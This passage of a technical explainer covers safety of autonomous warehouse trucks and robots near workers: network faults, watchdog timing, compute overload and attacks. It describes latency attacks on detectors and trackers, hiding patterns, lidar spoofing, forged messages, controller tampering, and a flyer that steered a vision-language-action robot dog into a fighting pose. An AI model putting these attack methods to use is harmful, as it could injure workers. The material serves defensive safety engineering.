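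If each message includes the time of the measurement, the receiver can estimate where the person is now. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, this reduced the error from 27 to 15 cm. The estimate assumes that people keep walking in the same direction, and when someone turned unexpectedly, the system sometimes listed them twice. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the correction lowered the share of people located correctly from 91% to 88%.

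This correction fails when the clocks disagree. If the camera's clock is 150 milliseconds ahead of the truck's, a position that is 150 milliseconds old looks new, and the software doesn't correct it. Roy, Hammarling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Validation of Quality of Control for Edge-Offloaded Collaborative Navigation*, avoided the problem by using only the robot's clock. The robot put its time on each message, the server returned that time with the resulting command, and the robot compared it with the current time on its own clock to calculate the command's age.

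A *varying delay* distorts the computed speed as well as the position. If two positions measured 20 milliseconds apart arrive 60 milliseconds apart, a tracker that uses arrival times computes a speed of 0.53 m/s for a worker who is walking at 1.6 m/s. Data arriving in the *wrong order* can reverse the computed direction. If the newer of these two positions arrives first, software that always uses the latest arrival shifts the worker's estimated position back by 3.2 cm and may compute that they are walking away.

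When a message is lost, the software either keeps the worker at their last known position or, after a few more missing messages, stops tracking them. The network can also lose commands on their way to the machine. Bragato, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Aware Control of AGVs in an Industrial Scenario*, simulated a vehicle that a remote computer steered round a figure of eight inside four walls. The vehicle kept its last speed and turning rate until a new command arrived. When 45% of the messages got through, it roughly followed the route but could hit a wall, and when 10% did, it mostly drove in circles.

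Roy and colleagues' robots also repeat their last command when a new one misses its deadline. In the simulated version of their controller, two robots stay farther apart the older the last update is. The same rule would make sense for the distance between robots and people.

*Corruption* changes the content of a message. Suppose the message gives the worker's distance as a whole number of millimetres, 1,685. If interference flips the binary digit worth 4,096, the truck receives 5,781, a distance at which it would not slow down.

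*Misrouting* delivers a correct message to the wrong machine, so a truck in aisle 3 may act on a message that aisle 4 is empty. Simple naming errors can cause this. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes two robot arms installed in a kitchen appliance factory. Both used the Robot Operating System (ROS 2), a widely used set of programs for controlling robots, and published their data under the same standard names. Neither arm ran reliably until the engineers added a different prefix to each arm's names. Such mistakes are not rare, and *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) lists seven bugs from mishandled prefixes and eight from names that did not match.

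### A frozen picture of an empty aisle

*Repetition* can be the most dangerous of these faults. Suppose the camera's software hangs while the aisle is empty, and the program that forwards the images keeps sending the last one 50 times a second. The image is sharp and in the right format, and the detector correctly finds nobody in it. A worker who then enters the aisle does not appear in the images, and the truck drives on at full speed.

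A frozen picture is easy to notice if it has a person in it, because the truck stands still until someone investigates. If the picture shows an empty aisle, work continues as usual, perhaps even faster.

*Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) describes a car in which ROS, its robot software, froze and delayed the rolling counter, a number that goes up with each message to the vehicle's controller. A counter exposes a freeze only if the program that raises it has itself frozen. If the program that forwards the camera's images numbers the messages, the count keeps rising even when the image is frozen. So the camera has to number or time-stamp each image when it takes it, and the truck's software has to check that number or time stamp.

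Engineers can also cause the fault on purpose. The test software in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), also written for a racing car, can repeat a value for any chosen number of messages.

### The black channel

Proving that every cable, switch and radio link on a site is reliable enough for a safety function would be a huge job, and the next change to the network might invalidate the proof. The standard IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2021) avoids this by treating the network as a *black channel*, an untrusted medium that may do anything to a message, and placing the safety checks in the devices at both ends.

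The sender adds a sequence number, an identifier and a checksum, which is a number computed from the contents of the message. The receiver recomputes the checksum, compares the other numbers with what it expects, and runs a watchdog. IEC also lists timestamps, return messages and duplicate transmission among the possible measures. OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures*, part of the safety rules for a widely used industrial data standard called OPC UA, matches the checks to the faults:

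| Fault | Check that catches it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Checksum | The recomputed checksum differs from the one in the message |
| Repetition | Sequence number, watchdog | Message 41 arrives again |
| Wrong order | Sequence number | Message 43 arrives before 42 |
| Loss | Sequence number, watchdog | Message 43 follows 41, or nothing arrives |
| Excessive delay | Watchdog | The reply arrives after the timeout |
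| Inserted message | Sequence number | A message has a number that is not due |
| Ordinary message that passes for a safety message | Sequence number, identifier, checksum | At least one of the three is wrong |
| Misrouting | Identifier | The message comes from the camera in aisle 4 |

The table has no separate row for varying delay because the watchdog reacts only when a message takes longer than the timeout. Clocks that disagree do no harm in this scheme because the receiver sends a numbered request and times the reply using only its own clock.

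Each check adds delay because it needs a trip in both directions. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, found that the average delay on a private 5G network rose from 15 to 27 milliseconds when they added the safety protocol. The additional data also took up radio capacity, so the number of devices that could share a radio track on the short-range link between the sensors and the 5G network fell from eight to four.

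The receiver discards every faulty message. If there are too many, it passes on fail-safe substitute values instead of real ones, as the OPC Foundation requires. The designer has to make sure that the substitute is safe. If 0 means that an aisle is empty and the substitute value is also 0, the machine will treat the aisle as empty when the network fails, even if someone is there.

None of these checks detects content that was already false when it was sent. Suppose the detector misses a crouching worker and the server sends the message "nobody in the aisle". The message has the correct sequence number and a matching checksum, and it arrives within 5 milliseconds, so it passes every check and the truck drives into the aisle. Ordinary programming errors get through in the same way. One of the bugs in the ROS study made a vehicle's software compute its rotation in the wrong direction, and a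 checksum calculated from that wrong value would still have matched.

The protection also leaves out part of the route. IEC intends these protocols only for safety devices, and an ordinary camera or a server that runs a learned detector is usually not one. Images from such a camera then reach the detector without these checks, and the black-channel approach protects the detector's output at best. IEC also notes that unauthorised access calls for further measures, because an attacker who alters a message can compute a new checksum for it.

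In the factory described by Ünal and colleagues, the emergency stop ran through a separate safety controller over Profisafe, a black-channel protocol, so it did not depend on the AI system's network. It took about half a second for a camera image to produce a result on a screen, half of it for the detector's computation and the rest for the network. The delay did no harm because the detector was checking cooker hoods for scratches rather than detecting people.

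### How long to wait before stopping

If the watchdog stops the truck at the first missing message, the truck will hardly move. Suppose the camera sends 50 messages a second, or 180,000 an hour, and the network loses 1% of them, each independently. The chance that two given messages in a row go missing is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so a watchdog that waits for two missing messages in a row would still cause about 18 needless stops an hour. For five in a row, the chance is 1 in 10 billion.

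A longer wait for data requires more distance, because someone may step into the aisle just after the last message. The truck and the person approach each other at 3.1 m/s, so every 20 milliseconds without data adds about 6 cm to the required distance.

| Missing messages before the truck stops | Time without data | Needless stops per hour | Added separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 1,800 | 0.06 m |
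| 2 | 40 ms | 18 | 0.12 m |
| 3 | 60 ms | 0.18 | 0.19 m |
| 4 | 80 ms | 0.0018 | 0.25 m |
| 5 | 100 ms | 0.00002 | 0.31 m |

Stopping after five missing messages instead of two requires 19 cm more clearance and seems to reduce needless stops from 18 an hour to one in more than six years of continuous driving. That reduction depends on losses being independent, but on a radio link they usually come in bursts. For example, a truck driving behind a steel rack may lose every message until it comes out again.

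Engineers often model this with a channel that switches between a good and a bad state, as the simulator of Bragato and colleagues can. In the simplest case, every message arrives in the good state and none in the bad one. If the network still loses 1% of the messages, but in bursts that average ten messages and have the same chance of ending after each one, there are 180 bursts an hour. About two thirds of them last at least five messages, so the truck makes about 118 needless stops an hour instead of 0.00002. Even if the bursts average only two messages, it makes 56.

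Cañete-Martín, Gómez-Jerez and colleagues (2024), in *Integration of 5G and Industrial Digital Models*, show that the average share of lost messages is a poor predictor of how often a vehicle stops. They simulated two driverless vehicles in a factory that makes car doors. One vehicle sent its position once a second, and the other stopped after three missing messages. With one combination of antenna position and radio setting, the network lost 9.8% of the messages and the vehicle stopped every 14.6 minutes on average. With another, the network lost slightly more, 10.5%, but the vehicle stopped every 25.5 minutes. If the losses had been independent, the stops would have come about every 19 and 16 minutes respectively, so the second combination would have caused more stops. The frequency of stops depended on where the vehicles spent their time and how far those places were from the antenna.

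In the worst configuration, the network lost 21% of the messages, the vehicle stood still 12% of the time, and the factory produced 5.9% less than it would have with a perfect network. Lost production on this scale puts pressure on a plant to lengthen the timeout. But a three-second timeout is already far too long near people, who can walk 4.8 m in that time.

Some interruptions outlast any sensible timeout. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2024) report in *FogROS2-PLR* that a robot moving from Wi-Fi to a mobile network may be cut off for anything from 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds. When they tried to test such a switch, they found that ROS 2 could not leave the network it had started on. They instead send every request over two networks at once and use whichever answer comes first. For a robot that follows a person round an office, 99% of the answers arrived within 160 milliseconds, compared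 with 194 over a single network. This method helps most when the two networks fail independently, but the same obstacle, such as a steel rack, can block both.

### Measured delays

Beuster and colleagues timed safety messages over Ethernet, Wi-Fi and private 5G in an office where other Wi-Fi networks were active. The table gives the range of average delays across four security settings, the longest delay in any of them, and how much closer the truck and the person would get in that time.

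| Network | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance closed at 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | 4.1 to 4.3 ms | 9.8 ms | 0.03 m |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.1 to 5.5 ms | 89.5 ms | 0.28 m |
| Private 5G | 27.0 to 30.9 ms | 61.4 ms | 0.19 m |

Wi-Fi is much faster than 5G on average, but its worst-case delay is longer, and a watchdog has to allow for the worst case. Beuster and colleagues therefore prefer 5G for safety functions and call its delay bounded, but their measurements can't establish a bound. They ran each setting for 10,000 cycles, which would take three minutes and twenty seconds at the rate of the camera in the timeout example, so a delay that occurs once a shift would probably not appear. They have not yet tested the network under heavy load or with many devices.

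Neither radio network would suit a machine designed for cables. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives typical watchdog timeouts as under 30 milliseconds, which is about the average delay on this 5G network, so the machine would stop constantly. An earlier test by the same group, *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024), covered the whole chain from a light barrier or emergency stop button to a robot. More than 99% of the signals took effect in under 99 milliseconds, and the slowest took 113.5. The worst delays of the individual parts add up to 149.6 milliseconds, and a careful designer would use that figure because those delays may one day coincide.

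A vehicle's position can greatly change these numbers. *On the Suitability of Wi-Fi for Interconnecting Moving Equipment in Industrial Environments* (2025) examines cases where two transmitters are out of each other's range and therefore send at the same time. The delay exceeded by only one message in a thousand was about ten times as long as when the transmitters were within range. A truck may need to move only a short distance for this to happen.

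Delays also arise in the middleware, the software that passes messages between a robot's programs. *Designing for Distributed Heterogeneous Modularity* (2025), which describes a modular robot for use on the moon, reports that the default middleware of ROS 2 made the entire network stutter, even with the latest Wi-Fi equipment and no other traffic. This middleware could not reliably support more than four robots. Switching to a different one largely solved the problem.

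Roy and colleagues used two small robots on a private 5G network to compare two settings of the ROS 2 middleware, one that resends lost messages and one that doesn't. With resending, the robots scored 51.5% better on a measure of how closely they kept to an ideal path. Resending is less useful for a stream of positions, because the camera has often sent a newer position by the time the old one arrives. It also makes delays harder to predict on a poor radio link, a problem that *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) addresses. Neither Roy and colleagues nor Bragato and colleagues measured how close a robot came to a person, though Bragato and colleagues' simulated walls are the closest to a collision test among these studies.

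Testing a network while it is idle can miss long delays, as Takács and colleagues found with their robot cell. On a public 5G network in Hungary, small test packets between the camera unit and a computer made the round trip in 20 milliseconds, within the 30 milliseconds the researchers required. When the unit tried to send 10 megabits a second, the average rose to 2.2 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 3.5 m. The cause was a mismatch between the modem and the network, which were supposed to be compatible, and neither the researchers nor the network provider could fix it. On another network at the same site, the response time rose from 12 to 108 milliseconds when there was other traffic. By comparison, the detector needed only 12.5 milliseconds to check for a hand.

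## When the computer is too busy to answer in time

The hand detector in the wireless robot cell needed only 12.5 milliseconds per check, but even a detector that fast can become much slower when its computer has other work to do. A truck's computer may also be building maps, planning routes and writing logs, and the detector then has to wait for processor time.

In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overload in robots that were not under attack. In one test, a small wheeled robot turned a corner and met an obstacle that was missing from its map. It could not see the obstacle before the turn, so it had to detect it and update the map quickly. With weaker onboard graphics processors, the chips that run most learned models, timely obstacle detection fell by 30%. Mapping and planning took up to 383% longer on onboard processors than on a data-centre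 one. More powerful onboard processors helped, but they drained the battery up to 160% faster. The corner test did not include a walking person, who would have left the robot even less time.

Even a system designed around a deadline can miss it. *IndoorBEV* (Li, 2026) describes a small lidar model for indoor robots that had to deliver each result within 200 milliseconds. The model took 169.6 milliseconds on average and 204.5 at most, and missed the deadline in 1.8% of frames. Four larger models that Li adapted for comparison missed it in every frame.

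The 4.5 milliseconds of lateness matter less than the normal delay. At five scans a second, a person who steps out just after a scan may have to wait 200 milliseconds for the next one and another 204.5 for its result. In that time, the person and the truck from the earlier examples get 1.25 m closer to each other. The delay can be even longer on heavier machines. *A real-time RGB-D perception pipeline for autonomous impact hammers in mining* (2026) reports that a rock-breaking machine takes about 380 milliseconds to produce a picture of its surroundings, not counting communication between its programs.

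### Why the same task can take longer

Shared processors are the simplest cause of delay. Pohland and colleagues found that when several robots use one remote computer, both computing time and network delay rise. Even on a single computer, variable clock speeds, which many processors use to save power, increase the total delay in ROS 2, according to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026).

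Programs also compete for *memory*. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined a setup in which removing duplicate boxes requires moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor. The calculations limited the speed on small onboard graphics processors, but the data transfer limited it on desktop models, where a faster graphics processor alone would not have helped much. In a cloud data centre, several customers may share the same memory connection, so another customer's program can slow down a truck's detector.

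The effects of *heat* take longer to appear. Processors lower their clock speed when they get too hot. In tests for *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a small Raspberry Pi computer began to slow down after 14 to 17 minutes, and its output rate eventually fell by about 24%. It was running a model that describes images in words, but a person detector that used the processor as heavily would heat it too. A ten-minute acceptance test would have missed the slowdown. When a separate AI chip did the processing, the processor stayed about 30 °C cooler and the speed hardly changed.

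A hot workplace makes this worse. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) simulated a robot with its computer in a sealed case. When the robot always used its large model at an air temperature of 45 °C, it went 12.5 seconds without an on-time detection, long enough for a person to walk 20 m. At 55 °C, it went 91 seconds.

A *queue of old frames* can turn a slight overload into a long delay. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 100 milliseconds and the detector needs 110 because the hall is crowded. If the program processes every frame in order, it falls another 10 milliseconds behind with each one. After a minute, it is working on images about 5.5 seconds old, and a worker may have walked almost 9 m since then. Results still arrive regularly, so a simple watchdog that only checks for regular output will not react.

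### The average and the worst case

The *worst-case execution time* is the longest a program can take on a given computer, whatever the input and whatever else the computer is doing. The separation distance has to allow for this time, since a person may step into the aisle during the slowest frame. A test shows only the longest time that occurred during measurement, such as Li's 204.5 milliseconds. Li also reports that 99% of frames finished within 196.7 milliseconds and that 1.8% took more than 200, which cannot both be correct.

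The neural network at the centre of a detector takes a fairly predictable amount of time to run, because it usually does the same calculations for an empty aisle as for a full one. How long the later steps take depends on what is in the image. If the program has to compare every pair of candidate boxes to remove duplicates, 100 boxes require 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes require 499,500, about a hundred times as many.

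The tracker compares each new detection with each existing track, so 20 of each make 400 pairs. Trackers keep a lost track for a while, often 30 frames. If a detector reported 300 objects in every frame and none of them matched an earlier one, the tracker could accumulate 9,000 tracks and have 2.7 million pairs to compare in the next frame.

A computer powerful enough to process 2.7 million pairs would be almost idle on a normal day, so few companies will want to pay for it. The cheaper method is to measure how long the tracker takes on ordinary scenes and add a margin. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this unsafe where someone may tamper with the images, because the tracker's running time depends on what is in them.

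### Attacks that slow the software down

A *latency attack* is an input made to slow a model down, whether or not it changes the model's answer. These attacks are worth studying even for a site that nobody will attack, because they show how much the running time can rise when only the image changes.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) altered video frames so that the detector reported many objects that weren't there. The false objects appeared in different parts of the image at different times and came back just before the tracker would have deleted them, so the number of tracks kept growing. Across four combinations of detector and tracker, the attack slowed the whole perception software by a factor of 28.4 on average. One combination went from about 21 milliseconds per frame to 1,082. During the extra delay, the truck and a walking worker would get 3.3 m closer to each other.

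The tracking step alone became 453.8 times slower on average. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with a formula in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. If a step normally takes a share f of the total time and becomes A times slower, the total time is multiplied by 1 + f(A − 1). The average slowdowns of the tracker and the whole program fit a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the time. If such a program normally needs 50 milliseconds and has a deadline of 100, the tracker must become nearly 18 times slower before the program misses a deadline. A large slowdown in one step may therefore do no harm if the designer left enough spare time.

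Ma and colleagues also tested the attack in a driving simulator, where the car crashed in 76 of 80 runs (95%). It crashed in 20% of runs with one earlier attack and 41% with another, and it never crashed without an attack.

These crash rates call for some caution because Ma and colleagues measured the delays separately and then added delays to the simulated car's perception, rather than running the attack inside the simulator. They tested only two traffic situations, with ten runs each. The crash rates also don't follow the measured delays. One earlier attack slowed the slowest tracker to 2,460 milliseconds per frame, by far the longest delay, and led to crashes in 45% of runs, while SlowTrack slowed a faster tracker to only 621 milliseconds and led to crashes in 85%. The experiment shows that late perception can cause crashes, but the 95% crash rate is not an estimate for a real car, let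 alone for a slow truck in a warehouse.

Some newer detectors work without duplicate removal, but TrackFlood shows that an attack can slow down the tracker instead. Gu and colleagues tested the attack on a computer built for robots and vehicles, with a deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, while the trackers slowed down. The table gives the share of deadlines missed when the attack changed each colour value in the image by at most 8 of 255 steps, and by at most 32.

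| Tracker | With YOLOv10 | With YOLO26 | With RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 0%, then 62% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 26% |
| OC-SORT | 0%, then 100% | 0%, then 72% | 0%, then 78% |
| DeepOCSORT | 0%, then 100% | 0%, then 88% | 0%, then 70% |
| BoT-SORT, no motion compensation | 0%, then 95% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 31% |
| BoT-SORT with motion compensation | 12%, then 100% | 9%, then 100% | 85%, then 100% |

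With the small change, most combinations of detector and tracker met every deadline. With the large change, some missed every deadline, but two missed none. So the choice of detector and tracker matters about as much as the strength of the attack.

The last row is also a case of ordinary overload, because RT-DETR with motion compensation was too slow for the deadline. Motion compensation corrects for the camera's own movement, which is useful on a moving truck, but it takes a long time however many objects are in view. The combination missed 70% of deadlines even at a change of 4 steps, which hardly slowed anything.

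### How practical the attacks are

Most of these experiments changed the digital image directly, which requires access to the camera, its software or the connection behind it. The attackers also knew the exact model. *Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025) examined whether such attacks would work under realistic conditions. Its evaluation method, EVADE, covered four published attacks on duplicate removal, 15 versions of the YOLO detector and seven kinds of hardware.

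An image prepared to slow down one version or size of the detector did not slow down the others. *Overload* (2023), which introduced one of the four attacks, had already reported the same for models within a single YOLO family. Attack patterns made to work on many images failed on a different collection of images, even when both collections showed road traffic. All three defences that EVADE tested reduced the number of false boxes.

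EVADE also found that when duplicate removal runs on a graphics processor, the attacks cannot produce enough boxes to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Another attack described in the survey by Gu and colleagues supports this. It raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, but the total time per image rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. At that setting the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before, which would be far more dangerous for a worker in the aisle than the 26 milliseconds of delay.

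EVADE covers only one family of detectors. The researchers based its conclusion about graphics processors on a calculation. They timed duplicate removal with artificial boxes and compared the results with the time budgets, but did not run each attack on each device. When duplicate removal runs on the main processor, the delay can still reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5, though it stays under 500 milliseconds with YOLOv8. The four attacks target duplicate removal, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that overload the tracker.

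EVADE also left out an attack whose code was not public. Muller, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Perception*, used projected light and, according to the survey, caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. *SlowPerception* (2024) also used a projector and reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds. Both results weaken the argument that latency attacks work only on digital images, although a projector in a factory aisle would be easier to notice than a changed file.

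EVADE gives good reason to think that these four attacks are hard to carry out, but a delay within its time budgets can still be long enough for a machine to hit someone nearby. A delay of 500 milliseconds may be acceptable for some driving tasks, but the truck in the earlier examples had room for only about 65 milliseconds of unexpected delay. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, it would hit the worker at full speed.

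### Limiting the work

The most direct defence is to cap the number of boxes or tracks. The cap limits how long a step can take only if the program applies it to that step's input, because capping the output helps only the next step.

A widely used version of YOLO sorts the candidate boxes, passes at most 30,000 to duplicate removal, and keeps at most 300 of the results. EVADE lowered the second limit to 10, and the number of boxes kept during an attack fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. Gu and colleagues point out in the survey that this doesn't show that duplicate removal became any faster, since the program discards the surplus only after doing that work. The lower limit does reduce the number of new detections that reach the tracker in each frame, but old tracks can still pile up there.

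The survey also describes TrackShield, a defence that caps the number of tracks and detections before the tracker compares them. Under the SlowTrack attack, tracking took 139.9 milliseconds per frame. The caps alone reduced this to 12.6, and deleting tracks that were probably false reduced it to 6.3. With both measures, the share of frames taking longer than 50 milliseconds fell from 100% to 0.7%, but the defence did not restore the tracking's accuracy. It hardly helped with a different tracker, because comparing people's appearance, which happens before the cap, still took more than 10 seconds.

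A cap can also discard the detection of a real person. Suppose a truck keeps only the ten detections with the highest confidence, and it detects 14 people walking through the hall at the end of a shift. The program drops the four detections with the lowest confidence. As an earlier section showed, these are likely to be people whose legs are hidden behind a pallet, and one of them may be right in front of the truck. The planner then gets no data about that person, even though the detector found them.

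TrackFlood gives an idea of how many objects a cap can discard. In street scenes without an attack, RT-DETR detected about 23 objects per frame, and a cap of ten kept only 42% of them. YOLO26 detected about six per frame, and the same cap kept 95%. A cap of three per region of the image prevents false objects from filling the whole list, but it would drop one of four people standing together.

Ranking detections by distance instead of confidence would keep the people closest to the truck on the list, as long as the measured distances are right. A designer can also treat a full list as a warning that the software may have dropped someone, and have the truck slow down or stop until the scene is less crowded. An attacker could use this to stop the truck, which is a nuisance but much better than a collision.

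Wang and colleagues instead trained the detector on attacked images so that it would produce fewer false boxes. This raised its speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a small onboard computer. The method needs no cap that could discard detections of people, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum processing time, and a new attack might get around it.

### Reserved processors, old frames and deadlines

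Reserving a processor for the detector keeps other programs from delaying it. Li applies a weaker form of this by running logging and diagnostics separately from the detection steps. For computers shared by several robots, Pohland and colleagues recommend either limiting the number of requests or guaranteeing resources to the most important tasks. A reserved processor may still share memory with other processors, though, and reserving one doesn't help when the detector or tracker itself has more work to do.

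The program can easily avoid a queue of old frames by keeping only the newest frame and dropping the rest, as Li also does. This is better than analyzing every frame late, because knowing where someone near a truck stood five seconds ago doesn't help them. In the example with 100 and 110 milliseconds, the program would skip about one frame in eleven, and a result would never be more than 210 milliseconds old.

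A *deadline monitor* checks whether each result arrives in time. It has to count from when the sensor recorded the frame. If it counts from when the detector started work, it measures a normal 110 milliseconds for every result, even when the queue has grown so long that the image is five seconds old. Li measures both times and uses the time since recording for the deadline.

The deadline must be somewhat longer than the normal running time. If a truck with Li's system stopped at every missed deadline, it would stop 324 times an hour at a miss rate of 1.8%. With a deadline of 250 milliseconds instead of 200, none of the measured frames would have stopped it, and the extra 50 milliseconds would require about 16 cm more distance.

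Besides stopping, Li's system can switch to a lighter model, examine a smaller area or reuse its last valid map. The lighter model cut the average time from 169.6 to 132.5 milliseconds, but its detection score in simulated scenes fell from 0.90 to 0.82, so the robot would detect less just when the scene is most demanding. Examining a smaller area is safe only if that area still covers every place from which a person could reach the truck before it stops. Reusing the last map is the riskiest choice near people because, like a frozen picture of an empty aisle, it would not show anyone who has since walked in.

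If the monitor runs on the same overloaded computer as the detector, its stop command may also be late. A separate controller can avoid this by stopping the truck whenever it has not received a recent enough result.

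## When an attacker falsifies what the machine knows

A controller that stops the truck when results are late will still accept a false result that arrives on time. An attacker who wants the truck to hit a worker can therefore falsify its information without delaying it. Some of these attacks need only a sheet of paper in front of the camera, while others require breaking into several company networks in turn.

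### The scene

A printed pattern can hide the person wearing it by lowering the detector's confidence score for that person below the detection threshold. Attackers can use software to adjust the pattern until a copy of the detector no longer reports people wearing it. When the pattern hides someone from the truck's detector, the truck drives on, as it does after an accidental missed detection.

The attacker needs no password or network connection, but does need a copy of the detector or of a similar one. Patterns made to slow down one version of a detector failed on others, as the previous section described, and patterns made to hide people may have the same limitation. In a factory, the attacker also has to get the pattern onto somebody else, because workers have no reason to wear one, unlike a burglar avoiding a surveillance camera. The attacker would most plausibly use the company's own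 vests, probably, since everyone on site wears them. The reflective strips that made some cars overlook a test dummy show that clothing can have this effect even when nobody designed it to.

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and instructions in words directly into movements. Because it has learned from text, printed words in view can also change what it does. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report from June 2026, describes a demonstration by VicOne, a vehicle and robot security company. VicOne had trained a robot dog to take a fighting stance when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart sign when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. At a security conference, researchers put a flyer with large bold words about combat readiness and detecting hostility in front of the picture of the woman, and the dog raised its fists.

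The dog had already learned both reactions, so the flyer only made it choose the wrong one. A single live demonstration also gives no success rate. But the attack needed only paper. Warehouses are full of printed words on boxes, signs and T-shirts, and a machine with this weakness might react to them by accident.

### The sensor signal

An attacker can also disturb the measurement without changing the scene. A bright light aimed at a camera can turn part of the image white, and the detector then finds nobody there.

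A lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse of light takes to return. Light travels one metre and back in about 6.7 nanoseconds, so a false pulse that arrives 6.7 nanoseconds after the real reflection indicates an object one metre farther away. In an empty aisle, a false pulse makes the truck stop for an obstacle that doesn't exist. Near a person, it can be much more dangerous, because a sensor that keeps only one reflection per direction may keep the false one instead of the real one. A shift of one metre would be enough to cause a collision, as calculated in an earlier section.

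An attacker using an infrared laser needs a clear line to the sensor and precise timing, which are harder to achieve when the truck is moving. Most published experiments on this attack concern road vehicles. People nearby may not notice the attack because they cannot see infrared light.

### Messages in transit

To alter a message, the attacker needs access to the network but does not have to be near the machine. The checksums described earlier do not prevent this. In a simplified example, a ceiling camera reports a worker's distance as 1,685 mm, and the checksum is the remainder after dividing that number by 97, which is 36. If interference changes the distance to 5,781, the receiver calculates a remainder of 58 instead of 36 and discards the message. But an attacker who changes the distance to 5,781 can also change the checksum to 58. The receiver then accepts the message, so the truck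 keeps its speed.

A longer checksum doesn't stop forgery, because anyone who knows the rule can calculate the right value. With 32 binary digits, a randomly garbled message has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing, but a forged message with the right value always passes.

A *message authentication code* is a check value calculated from the message and a secret key. Only the sender and the receiver have the key, so a forger has to guess the code. If it has 64 binary digits, each guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right. An attacker can still record a genuine message that the aisle is empty and resend it when someone is there, and the code will match because the message is unchanged. The sender therefore has to include the sequence number or the time in the calculation, so that the attacker cannot give an old message a new number or time.

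This protection need not add much delay. In Beuster and colleagues' tests on private 5G, the choice of security setting changed the average delay by less than 4 milliseconds. The truck and a walking worker get about 1.2 cm closer to each other in 4 milliseconds.

Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues wrote in *Robot Hazards* (2018) that the networks connecting a robot's own sensors and motors often lacked even a simple authentication check. They worked for a robot-security company, which had an interest in pointing this out, but recent disclosures support them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, watch its cameras, steer it and change its sensors. Another flaw let an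 attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and stop them from regaining control. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, which published the flaws, knew of no fix.

Each program on a robot should be able to send only the data its job requires. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes an addition to ROS that works this way. A server tracks which programs send and receive each kind of data, and issues a separate key for each kind. An attacker who took over the logging program would not have the key for sending people's positions.

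Authentication cannot prevent an attacker from blocking messages, but if the truck has a watchdog, blocking them stops the truck. This reduces production but does not endanger the worker.

### The controller's settings

An attacker who gets into the controller does not need to forge messages. Suppose someone changes the truck's stored deceleration from 3 to 6 m/s². With a person 1.685 m away, the formula now permits a speed of 2.35 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. The brakes are no stronger, so at that speed the truck needs 2.77 m, which is 1.09 m more than it has. This happens even though the detector has found the person and the measured distance is correct and up to date.

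In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues showed in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* what an attacker could do with network access alone. Working with a caged ABB robot arm in a laboratory, they took over its main computer without a valid login by exploiting programming errors and passwords built into the software. This gave them access to settings that included speed limits and the characteristics of the brakes. ABB had encrypted the most sensitive files, but the controller derived the key from the file's name and sometimes part of its contents, so the researchers could read and rewrite them.

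In one test, Quarta and colleagues halved a control setting for the robot arm's first joint, and the arm strayed from its straight path by less than 2 mm. That could ruin a workpiece but would rarely hurt anyone. In a second test, more worrying for operators, they altered the software of the teach pendant, the handheld unit for programming and moving the robot. The pendant then showed manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. An operator who trusted the display might walk up to an arm that could start moving without warning. The emergency stop on this robot ran through electrical wiring, but they expect a misled operator to react too slowly to a sudden movement.

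The researchers did not run the tests most likely to break the robot. They prepared false calibration files that would drive its joints past their limits, then showed the files to a technician who normally operated the robot. The technician confirmed that the effect would be destructive. They demonstrated the false display in the laboratory, but the violent movement is supported only by the technician's judgement. They also examined the software of ABB's YuMi, a robot that works beside people without a cage, and found evidence that an attacker could switch it from manual to automatic mode, but they had no YuMi to test. ABB patched or mitigated the flaws the researchers reported.

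Similar flaws still turn up in robots on the market. In May 2026, Universal Robots warned in *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) that anyone who could reach a certain network port on its collaborative arms could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in, if the service behind that port was switched on. The company released a fix, and nobody was known to have exploited the flaw at the time. Vera Mens, who found it, told SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that the networks these robots use often have no internal divisions. An attacker who gets in anywhere could then take over one robot, possibly endangering people, or a whole fleet.

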